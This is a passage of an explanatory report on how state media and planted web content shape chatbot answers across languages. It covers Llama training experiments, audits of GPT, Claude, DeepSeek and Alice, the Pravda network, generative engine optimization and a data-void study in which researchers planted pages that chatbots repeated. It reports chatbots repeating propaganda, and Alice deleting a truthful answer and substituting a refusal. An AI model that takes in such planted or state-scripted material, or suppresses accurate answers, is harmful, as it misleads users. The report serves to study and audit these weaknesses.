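The researchers also repeated the experiment with the same post-training instructions translated into Chinese, and all three kinds of text had a smaller effect. Because the content was the same, the language of post-training made the difference. Perhaps training in Chinese overwrites more of what the model has just learned in Chinese than training in English does. If commercial models behave the same way, a developer that post-trains mainly in English will correct slants in other languages less thoroughly.

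The size of the effect does not carry over to commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted news shortly before the test, and recent training tends to have more influence than earlier training. Every additional document in the experiment was scripted, whereas only 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents matched state text at all. The researchers also updated only a small set of added weights, rather than the whole model, to save computing power. They found the same pattern with Llama 3.1, so it is not limited to one model. The experiment shows that such text can influence a model, but it does not measure how much it has influenced ChatGPT.

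### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers tested this with a plan they had registered in advance. GPT-3.5 answered questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?" in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine people fluent in Chinese then chose the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing which one came from the Chinese prompt.

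On 70 questions about China, raters chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which was no different from chance. However, most raters preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt on some of those 191 questions and the answer to the English prompt on others. Language therefore affected answers about other countries too, but the effects largely cancelled out in the average.

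In a larger version of the test, an LLM judged which answers were more favorable. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. In both families, the more capable model had the larger gap. Chinese prompts also produced more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in several models, but not about the United States or the United Kingdom.

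GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers, and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models' answers. A judge's bias toward its own model family would not have distorted these results, because both answers in each pair came from the same model. The researchers also used a sample of human labels to correct for the judges' errors, and the results barely changed.

The developer can matter more than the language. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more favorable answer about China on 99% of the questions. Their evidence for influence through training text therefore complements the explanation that governments influence the companies they regulate.

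Blunt questions about leaders may not resemble what people type into a chatbot. The fifth study therefore used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favorable answers in Chinese than in English.

From a hand-labeled sample, the researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese WildChat conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such prompts in the sample, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. The writing requests may influence more people than the users themselves, because a slanted essay can reach readers who never used the chatbot.

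### From China to 37 countries

China has an unusually powerful system of press control, so the sixth study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Much of the text about national politics in those languages probably comes from the country's own media. English, Spanish and Arabic would not work because many governments and publishers share them.

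Four models answered about 134 questions on each country's political system, institutions and leaders in both the national language and English. An LLM judge chose the more favorable answer from each pair. It chose the national-language answer more often for countries with less press freedom, as measured by Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

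The researchers tested whether some languages produce warmer answers about any country. When the models answered questions about the United States and China in the same languages, press freedom generally did not predict the results, although answers in the languages of less free countries favored China somewhat. The researchers also tested whether the pattern arose because English answers were harsher about authoritarian countries. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese made little difference, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese.

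Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models. The authors attribute Claude's smaller differences to its reluctance to judge politicians. Most of the evidence therefore concerns countries and their institutions. Also, only ten of the 37 countries were unfree, meaning they fell in the two lowest of the index's five categories.

### What else could explain the pattern?

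The cross-national result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They may have less text online, so a model may have fewer critical sources in their languages whatever the government does. Their citizens may also hold different views. Chupilkin found that models' answers about the war in Ukraine followed public opinion as well as government policy. State media, ordinary patriotism and personal experience can all shape public opinion. He argues that identifying the cause would require examining the training text and testing how changes to it affect the answers.

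The Llama experiment did this for Chinese, but it cannot fully separate state control from other reasons Chinese text might favor China. Its general web documents also made the model more favorable to China, even though they contained no text that matched the state-coordinated articles. Many of these documents came from a censored internet, so part of their effect may come from criticism that censors removed, and part from what Chinese writers would have said anyway. The extra effect of scripted news is strong evidence that state media matters, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in commercial models it explains.

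The language of a question can also change the answer without propaganda. Waight and colleagues expect any institution to influence models most when it produces much of the text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Childhood vaccine schedules meet most of these conditions. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations, such as the age for a second dose, from 59 countries and asked three models about them in each country's main language.

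In every language, the models most often gave the American schedule. Even where the country's own recommendation differed, they gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. But they were more likely to give the local recommendation when the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give it 8% of the time in a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% of the time in one with 98%. The local health ministry's text therefore still has some effect on the advice parents get when they ask in their own language.

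Retrieval can also make a model's answers differ between languages, whatever the model learned in training. Li and colleagues gave four models questions about 251 disputed territories, along with articles from the state media of the countries that claim them. In one condition, for example, a question about Crimea in Russian came with Russian articles, and the same question in Ukrainian came with Ukrainian ones. The models' answers then differed more between languages than when the articles came from all the claimants. English articles that states published for foreign readers widened the differences more than articles in the states' own languages did. Either the English articles were more one-sided, or the models accepted claims more readily in English.

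Mixing the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate. Agreement with Wikipedia, the study's reference, was lowest with the mixed articles. The study tested four models, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and newer models may handle conflicting sources better. When a chatbot searches the web, differences between languages could come from the search results, the training data or both, and auditors cannot identify the cause from the finished answer alone.

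### Results for newer models

The paper's tests of commercial models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since retired most of those models, so the researchers repeated the main audits on current ones and published the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would mean that answers became steadily more favorable as press freedom fell, with no exceptions. The correlation is this strong partly because each country's score averages many questions, about 135 according to *Cross-National Audit*, which removes much of the random variation. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone. The pattern therefore persists in current models, though the stronger correlation does not clarify its cause.

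Every current model the researchers tested was also more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more favorable in Chinese than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable of nine models in both languages. Some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", so comparing its Chinese and English answers would understate how closely it follows the government's position.

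Memorization rates were much higher than in the paper, as the researchers expected from larger models, but changes in the test make the increase hard to measure. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The new scoring method, applied to both old and new models, looks for the missing words anywhere in the reply instead of only at its start, so longer replies have more chances to match. Comparing state-coordinated phrases with ordinary web text within each model is more reliable, because both went through the same test. Current models still completed the state-coordinated phrases at least as often.

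### How models hide the source

A chatbot that answers from its training data cannot show where a claim came from, because the model has no record of which documents shaped an answer. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering because it "severs information and opinion from their source". They consider it similar to a covert information operation in effect but not in intent.

In the Chinese case, copied wording has often lost its link to its source before training begins. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing every such site from the training data would leave most of the copied wording in place. The true share from official sites may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' list was incomplete. A developer could also hide the difference between languages by translating questions before the model answers them, but the researchers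 point out that this would remove only a visible symptom.

The paper's six studies show that state media can change a model's answers and probably has. They did not measure whether those answers change what users believe, or whether users would be more skeptical if they knew the source. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, goes further and concludes from the paper that investments in state-run media "are paying dividends".

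The dates of the scripted articles support the authors' view that the influence so far has been unintentional. Chinese officials scripted the articles for domestic readers between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could hardly have planned to influence chatbots. Officials who write scripts today, however, know that models may learn from them.

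## Do models repeat more false claims in some languages than in others?

In a 2026 audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, chatbots repeated pro-China false claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. The evidence for Russian is weaker. One Russian chatbot behaves very differently in Russian and English, but some other widely quoted results are based on a few questions or count refusals as failures.

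These audits record whether a model repeats or rejects claims or narratives that the auditors consider disproved. This is a narrower measure than the favorable answers in Waight and colleagues' experiments, since praise for a government can be accurate.

### What NewsGuard counts as a failure

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in seven languages on false stories in the news. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51.3% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43.3% in German, 43% in English, 38.7% in Italian and 34.3% in French. The chatbots failed less often in French and Italian than in English, although English dominates their training text.

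A "failure" in this audit is either an answer that contains the false claim or a non-response, so the failure rates don't measure how often the chatbots gave false information. NewsGuard's later monthly report for June 2025 covered 330 responses from 11 chatbots, of which 94 contained false information, 38 were non-responses and 198 refuted the claim (NewsGuard, 2025). The failure rate was 40%, but only 28.5% of the responses contained false information.

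The difference between the Russian and English failure rates in the seven-language audit could come entirely from non-responses. The audit's percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language, which would mean 165 failures in Russian and 129 in English. Thirty-six extra non-responses in Russian would produce that gap with no extra false claims, and the chatbots gave about that many non-responses in June. The failure rates alone therefore do not establish NewsGuard's claim that the chatbots generated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, though it may be true.

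The distinction also matters when comparing developers. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions about subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so the 53% is not the rate at which they repeated propaganda.

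### Pro-China claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard's July 2026 audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, gives a clearer comparison because it reports false answers without adding non-responses. Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, five about Taiwan and five targeting the West. The main results cover two prompts for each claim, one asking about it neutrally and one assuming it was true and requesting details. That makes 220 answers in each language. The table shows how many contained false information.

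| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| All ten claims | 24% | 33% |

The subject mattered more than the language. Chatbots gave false answers more often to English questions about Taiwan than to Mandarin questions about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest this is because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply much of what a chatbot can find. These stories fall into a data void, as discussed earlier, and asking in English doesn't avoid it.

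The gap between languages is about 20 answers out of 220. Each claim accounts for 22 answers in each language, so a single claim that every chatbot debunked in English and repeated in Mandarin could produce a gap of that size. Increasing the number of claims to 50 would strengthen the audit more than adding 50 chatbots.

Figures for individual chatbots are even weaker evidence, because each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language. Meta's chatbot was "2.5 times likelier" to spread a false claim in Mandarin, but that means five false answers in Mandarin and two in English. DeepSeek's rate rose from 30% in English to 50% in Mandarin, or from six false answers to ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Any of these differences could be due to chance, but the three reversals make it hard to argue that Mandarin is riskier on every chatbot.

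NewsGuard also counted stock phrases from Chinese officials and state media, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China". They appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. This gap is proportionally larger than the one for false claims, and it fits Waight and colleagues' finding that models memorize distinctive official wording. NewsGuard was right to report the two counts separately, because a stock phrase can express a political position without making a checkable false claim.

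These percentages don't estimate how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use, because NewsGuard chose known false claims that were already circulating, and half of the main prompts were worded as if the claims were true. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. Anyone repeating the audit would need to check the chatbot versions, because NewsGuard lists ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, the same versions of Grok and Gemini it named in early 2025.

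### Sixty models without web access

A chatbot with web access may repeat a falsehood it has just found or one it learned in training. In a benchmark that drew wide attention in June 2026, the government-funded Institute of the Estonian Language ruled out the first possibility by testing 60 models without web search or other tools. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* describes 75 neutrally, biasedly or manipulatively worded questions on 14 Russian propaganda narratives. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the model repeated Russian talking points.

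Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* describes questions put to models in English, Russian and Estonian. The questions covered claims including that Russia is legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones and that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians are not distinct peoples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came next, while Mistral's most advanced model ranked 47th.

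This ranking combines the three languages, so it is more useful for comparing developers than languages. A model could rank low by doing badly in all three or by failing only in Estonian. Comparing languages requires the separate score for each one. The Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, also has an "overall" score, but it averages as many as six benchmarks, including tests of idioms and trivia, and does not measure resistance to propaganda.

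The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may have favored Claude models, as one of the three judges that Amayuelas and colleagues tested favored models from its own family. Disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, validated the Estonian judge, which shows that its scores are broadly sensible but doesn't rule out favoritism. To do that, the experts would have to grade answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the institute would then check whether the judge's scores exceed the experts' by more for Claude models than for others.

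Favoritism by the judge could explain why Claude models finished ahead of Nvidia's and Alibaba's, but it can't easily explain why Mistral's finished so far behind Nvidia's and Alibaba's, since the judge isn't related to any of the three companies' models. For comparisons between languages, a more serious risk is that the judge reads Estonian less well than English, which could make the Estonian answers look safer than they are.

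The Financial Times' *Europe's AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds* reports Mistral's reply that the institute had tested its "raw models, before they are tuned and controlled by customers". Mistral added that its Vibe Work product has filters to detect and block disputable sources. The first point is fair, because a finished product may behave better than the model inside it. But Trabucchi points out that many governments and security agencies can't send confidential data to a commercial cloud service and instead run open models themselves. They would have to add their own protection. A source filter would also have made no difference in the institute's test, because the models didn't consult any sources.

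Euronews (2026) reports that in an April 2026 NewsGuard audit, Mistral's consumer chatbot, Le Chat, repeated falsehoods about Russia, Iran and China 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. If NewsGuard used its usual 30 prompts per language, the difference is only two answers, so the audit is evidence that Le Chat performs poorly in both languages rather than that it has a particular problem with French.

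### Seven questions about the war in Ukraine

Alice, a chatbot made by the Russian technology company Yandex, shows the most striking contrast between two languages. In January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, asked Alice and five other chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, including whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre and whether it had hosted secret bioweapon laboratories. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and never refused to answer in Russian, but refused 86% of the same questions in English.

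The 86% rate means Alice endorsed propaganda on six of the seven questions in Russian. If those seven were a random sample of many similar questions, an exact 95% interval for Alice's true rate would run from roughly 42% to 99.6%, so it could endorse propaganda on fewer than half of such questions or on nearly all of them. The contrast between the languages is much more certain than either rate. If six refusals had fallen at random among the 14 Russian and English questions, the chance of all six being in English would have been about 1 in 430.

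Samokhodskyi also recorded a video in which Alice wrote a truthful answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. The underlying model could evidently produce the truthful answer, so at least in that case another part of the system removed it. An auditor who saw only the final reply could not have told whether the model lacked the information or its answer had been removed.

DeepSeek's result is less certain. It answered all seven questions accurately in English and in Ukrainian, but in Russian it used Kremlin terms in two of its seven answers (29%), such as "special military operation" for the invasion. If those two answers had been randomly distributed among the 21 it gave in the three languages, there would have been a one in ten chance that both were in Russian. On its own, the result could easily be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Chupilkin, who used far more data and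 found weaker support for Ukraine in Russian.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for presenting facts as matters of opinion in 5% to 19% of cases, as when one replied that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". He argues that international courts and investigations have settled that question, which would make the evasive answer a factual error. Readers who think that "provoked" calls for a judgment will see it as a political stance instead. This dispute doesn't affect the labels for answers about laboratories and Bucha.

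### Models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian

*Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether a model adapted for Ukrainian users resists Russian propaganda better than one adapted for Russian users. It compared the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had built by training it further. Lapa and MamayLM, the latter from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, were made for Ukrainian, and Saiga was made for Russian. Because all four share the same base, differences between them should come from the added training.

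Kamińska and Klynina wrote prompts about ten disputed narratives, such as that Ukraine has a Nazi regime or that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. For each, a model had to divide 100% between the position they considered documented and the Russian one. They used two kinds of prompt:

- The analytical prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments for both positions and then give its percentages.
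- The conversational prompt asked for about three sentences on each position before the percentages.

The study tested four models on ten narratives in three languages with two kinds of prompt, which produced 240 results. The table shows average support for the documented position when the analytical prompt was in Russian.

| Model | Adapted for | Support for the documented position |
|---|---|---|
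| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | No particular community | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa gave the Russian position the larger share on six of the ten narratives. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Lapa gave the documented position 30%, while Saiga gave it 95%. Their answers listed similar facts, but Saiga's described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as a legitimate side of a historical debate. Lapa was also below the four-model average in the other languages, by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian.

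Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but MamayLM's result weakens it. MamayLM was also made for Ukrainian, and in Russian it scored almost as high as Saiga. Since only one of the two Ukrainian-oriented models did badly, the results show that a model's intended community is a poor guide to its answers, but not that Ukrainian adaptation makes a model more vulnerable.

The kind of prompt changed some results as much as the choice of model did. In Russian, MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with the analytical prompt and slightly below it with the conversational one. Gemma gave 35% to the position that Ukrainians are a distinct nation when it had to rank arguments, and 75% when it answered briefly. In the longer, ranked answer, it concluded that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, but then gave the higher percentage to the opposing position.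 When a percentage contradicts the model's text in this way, it is a doubtful measure of what a user would take away from the answer.

Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the content of the training text matters more than a model's national origin. They suggest that Russian-language writers have argued over these narratives for decades, so Saiga's training text may include many rebuttals, while Lapa's may be mostly literature and everyday Ukrainian. They measured the effect of the prompt but did not examine either model's training text, so this explanation, though plausible, remains a hypothesis.

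Some narratives produced little disagreement. All four models gave 75% to the documented position on Crimea's annexation when the analytical prompt was in Russian, and even Lapa never went below 60% on the Bucha massacre. The researchers suggest that extensive legal and forensic records keep the answers stable. They ran every prompt five times and got the same percentages each time, because their settings removed randomness from the models' word choice. Commercial chatbots are less predictable. Kamińska and Klynina cite an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) in which the same question could get an accurate answer in one session and a false one in another.

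### Poor skills, slanted sources or thin safeguards?

A model that is less capable in a language should make more mistakes there on every subject, whether or not anyone spreads propaganda about it. In a 2026 audit of information about US voting rules, for example, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting even if no foreign government planted it.

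Weak language skills are a less convincing explanation for Russian and Chinese. Russian is the second most common language in Takase and Honda's sample of the web, yet models in NewsGuard's 2025 audit failed more often in Russian than in Italian, German or French. Poor comprehension also can't explain why DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more false answers in Mandarin than in English.

Slanted sources are a more plausible explanation for those cases, since they should matter most on subjects where a government publishes heavily in the language of the question. When NewsGuard asked Mistral's chatbot in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it found no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin, it said they had and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a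 NATO-affiliated centre's study of chatbot answers to questions about Latvia's election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. A chatbot can cite such a source to refute it, so these figures are not rates of false answers.

Search results can't be the only route, because the Estonian benchmark found large differences between models without web access. Those differences must come from training text and post-training. None of these audits asked the same models the same questions with search on and off, which would show how much each route contributes to a gap between languages.

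The effect of safeguards is the hardest to isolate. If developers train models to reject falsehoods mainly in English, the models should be easier to mislead in other languages, especially when a user is trying to get a false story written. NewsGuard's third kind of prompt imitates such a user, but its 24% and 33% figures exclude answers to those prompts. In the one example it describes, Inflection's chatbot was asked in English to write a post with a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister, and refused because it would not spread unverified claims. Asked in Mandarin, it replied that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. It did not write the post in either language, so the safeguard against the false story may have worked in Mandarin too, with the model repeating a slogan it had learned.

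A system's controls can also reduce accuracy. In the recorded case, the controls on Yandex's Alice removed a true statement about Bucha. That deletion and Alice's refusals in English are not evidence of weak safeguards.

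## Can outsiders plant material that chatbots then repeat?

Outsiders can plant material that chatbots repeat when almost nobody else has written about the subject. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one web page for each of 56 invented claims, and material from those pages turned up in 31% of chatbots' answers to questions about the claims. Answers about well-covered subjects are much harder to influence. In the largest of the six audits compared below, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), leading models' answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time. The evidence on planting material in training data comes from models that researchers trained themselves. It is stronger for planting one narrow behavior than for changing a commercial model's politics.

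### Two points of entry

Planted text can reach a chatbot's users through retrieval or through training data. Retrieval is easier to study because researchers can publish a harmless false claim, ask a chatbot about it and check whether the answer repeats it, and because the chatbot often links to the page it used.

Planted training text leaves no such link, so researchers add text to the training data of their own models, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, and infer what might happen in commercial models.

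Audits of chatbots with web access usually can't show whether a false claim came from a web search or from training data. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 21 answers supported a Kremlin falsehood, but only four of them used links to the Pravda network as support. The rest may have drawn on other websites or on training data, or the model may have accepted the premise of the question.

Web search has probably made retrieval the more important route for recent news. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, they went from declining 31% of questions to declining none as they began searching the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among the questions they answered, the false share therefore rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If the questions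 they used to decline were no harder than the rest, roughly half of the overall increase from 18% came from answering more questions.

### What the Pravda network is

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing its own. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that it has about 150 sites and publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. The Daily Declaration (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project of more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. The project considered this estimate too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

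*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that the network addresses audiences in more than 80 countries. Alyukov and colleagues call English its key language, but it also publishes in languages with few speakers, such as Finnish and Danish. It has few readers. NewsGuard's March 2025 report cited traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of its English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

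### Does it aim at models?

The scale of the network and its small readership are well documented, but its purpose is an inference. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, writes that it tries to dominate search engines and infect AI models rather than reach people, and DFRLab says much the same. This is plausible, since it would explain why the network publishes so much text for so few readers. But the operators may mainly want to rank high in ordinary search results, or to impress whoever pays them. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

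At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, whom Sadeghi describes as a Kremlin propagandist, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

Leaked files provide more detailed evidence of intent. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026), Baker and Bengani describe plans by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm sanctioned by the US, the UK and the European Union. The firm's Project 2026 was a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape how people and chatbots understand politics. Zaikova reports in *Bloomberg* that the leak comprises 73 documents from 2023 to 2026, and that the firm planned such reference sites especially for Armenia. An encyclopedia in Armenian would have far fewer competitors than one in English. The files show what one contractor intended,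 but they don't reveal the Pravda network's aims or show that any chatbot changed its answers.

Companies already sell this kind of influence for ordinary marketing. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means shaping web content so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve, cite or summarize it. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies and values the market at $1.01 billion in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a Chinese state television investigation that used one such service to promote a nonexistent fitness tracker. Chatbots recommended it within hours, and some still did a day after the program exposed the trick.

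Israel's government also has an interest in GEO. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* cites US foreign-agent filings showing that an advertising agency working for Israel paid a contractor $900,000 to develop a project and another $100,000 for two months of work. The payment figures don't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

### Six audits side by side

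The six audits below tested chatbots with different material. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues used claims that the Pravda network had spread, while Maristany de las Casas, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked about the war in Ukraine more generally. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded this organization, which poses as a human rights group. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Greene and Shapiro generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine.

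| Audit | Design | Languages | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, 450 answers | English | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | English | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited the Pravda network |
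| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions, 300 answers | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 false claims, 3,000 answers | English, French, German | One model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral | 16.6% served the propaganda's aims |
| NPR with NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions, 180 answers | English | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 7% failed to challenge the falsehood at all; about 75% debunked it |
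| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Not specified | Five leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The results can't be read as a decline from 33% to under 10%, because each audit used different questions and counted different things.

### Why the figures differ

Changing only the wording of a question can double how often Russian state-attributed sources appear in chatbots' answers. Maristany de las Casas asked about each topic in three ways. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting such a view. One such request was for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting attacks in Europe. With only neutral questions, the audit's headline figure would have been about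 a tenth instead of almost a fifth.

Chatbots also cite the network more often when the question is obscure. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, each prompt produced 32 answers. Five prompts closely matched claims that had appeared only in Pravda stories, and 20 of their 160 answers cited the network. Another five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of their 160 answers cited it. The remaining three concerned widely debunked claims, and none of their 96 answers cited it. In NewsGuard's own audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to the network, close to the 9% that Alyukov and colleagues found with NewsGuard's prompts. The two audits' results therefore differ much less on how often chatbots cite the network than on how often they repeat its claims.

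Part of that disagreement is about definitions. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. But their 5% figure leaves out about ten answers that presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports." Miller and colleagues count an answer as serving propaganda if it treats the source as a legitimate part of the debate. By that standard, the 5% would rise to at most 7.5% (31 of 416 answers), so this difference can't explain most of the gap with NewsGuard's 33%.

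The definition matters more in the other audits. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of NPR's 180 chatbot answers failed to challenge the false narrative. About three-quarters debunked it, and the remaining 18% or so fell in between. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph. The failure rate is therefore 7% or about 25%, depending on whether such answers count as failures. In the Demos audit, another 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. That omission is a problem, but it doesn't mean the chatbot endorsed a falsehood.

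Citing a propaganda site is also a different failure from repeating its claims. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported falsehoods, while Copilot provided almost all the links to the Pravda network. Greene and Shapiro likewise found that the best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely took Kremlin positions. A count of citations, such as the one by the think tank FDD (2026), measures which sources users see but cannot distinguish links in rebuttals from other links.

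Some of the models tested were old or lacked the safeguards of finished products. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien reports OpenAI's objection that Demos tested a retired model, GPT-4.1 Mini, that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral objected, as it had to the Estonian benchmark, that the study tested a raw model and not its finished assistant. These objections make the 16.6% a less reliable estimate for people who use the main chatbots today, but they matter less for people who use other products built on such models.

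Sample size also matters, especially the number of different claims, as in NewsGuard's Mandarin audit. If one more prompt in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues had fooled every chatbot, their 5% would have been about 13%. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticize earlier audits for using few questions, not explaining how they chose them, and neglecting random variation in the answers. Their own 6,000 questions largely solve the first problem. Of the six figures, theirs is the best estimate of how often leading models repeat Kremlin narratives across many subjects. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. But an average over thousands of questions can be low even if chatbots fail badly on the few subjects that lack reliable sources.

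NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. Chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood 12 of 180 times (7%), and search engines 18 of 120 times (15%). A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If it accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links, although Google's debunked most of the falsehoods.

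### Grooming or data voids?

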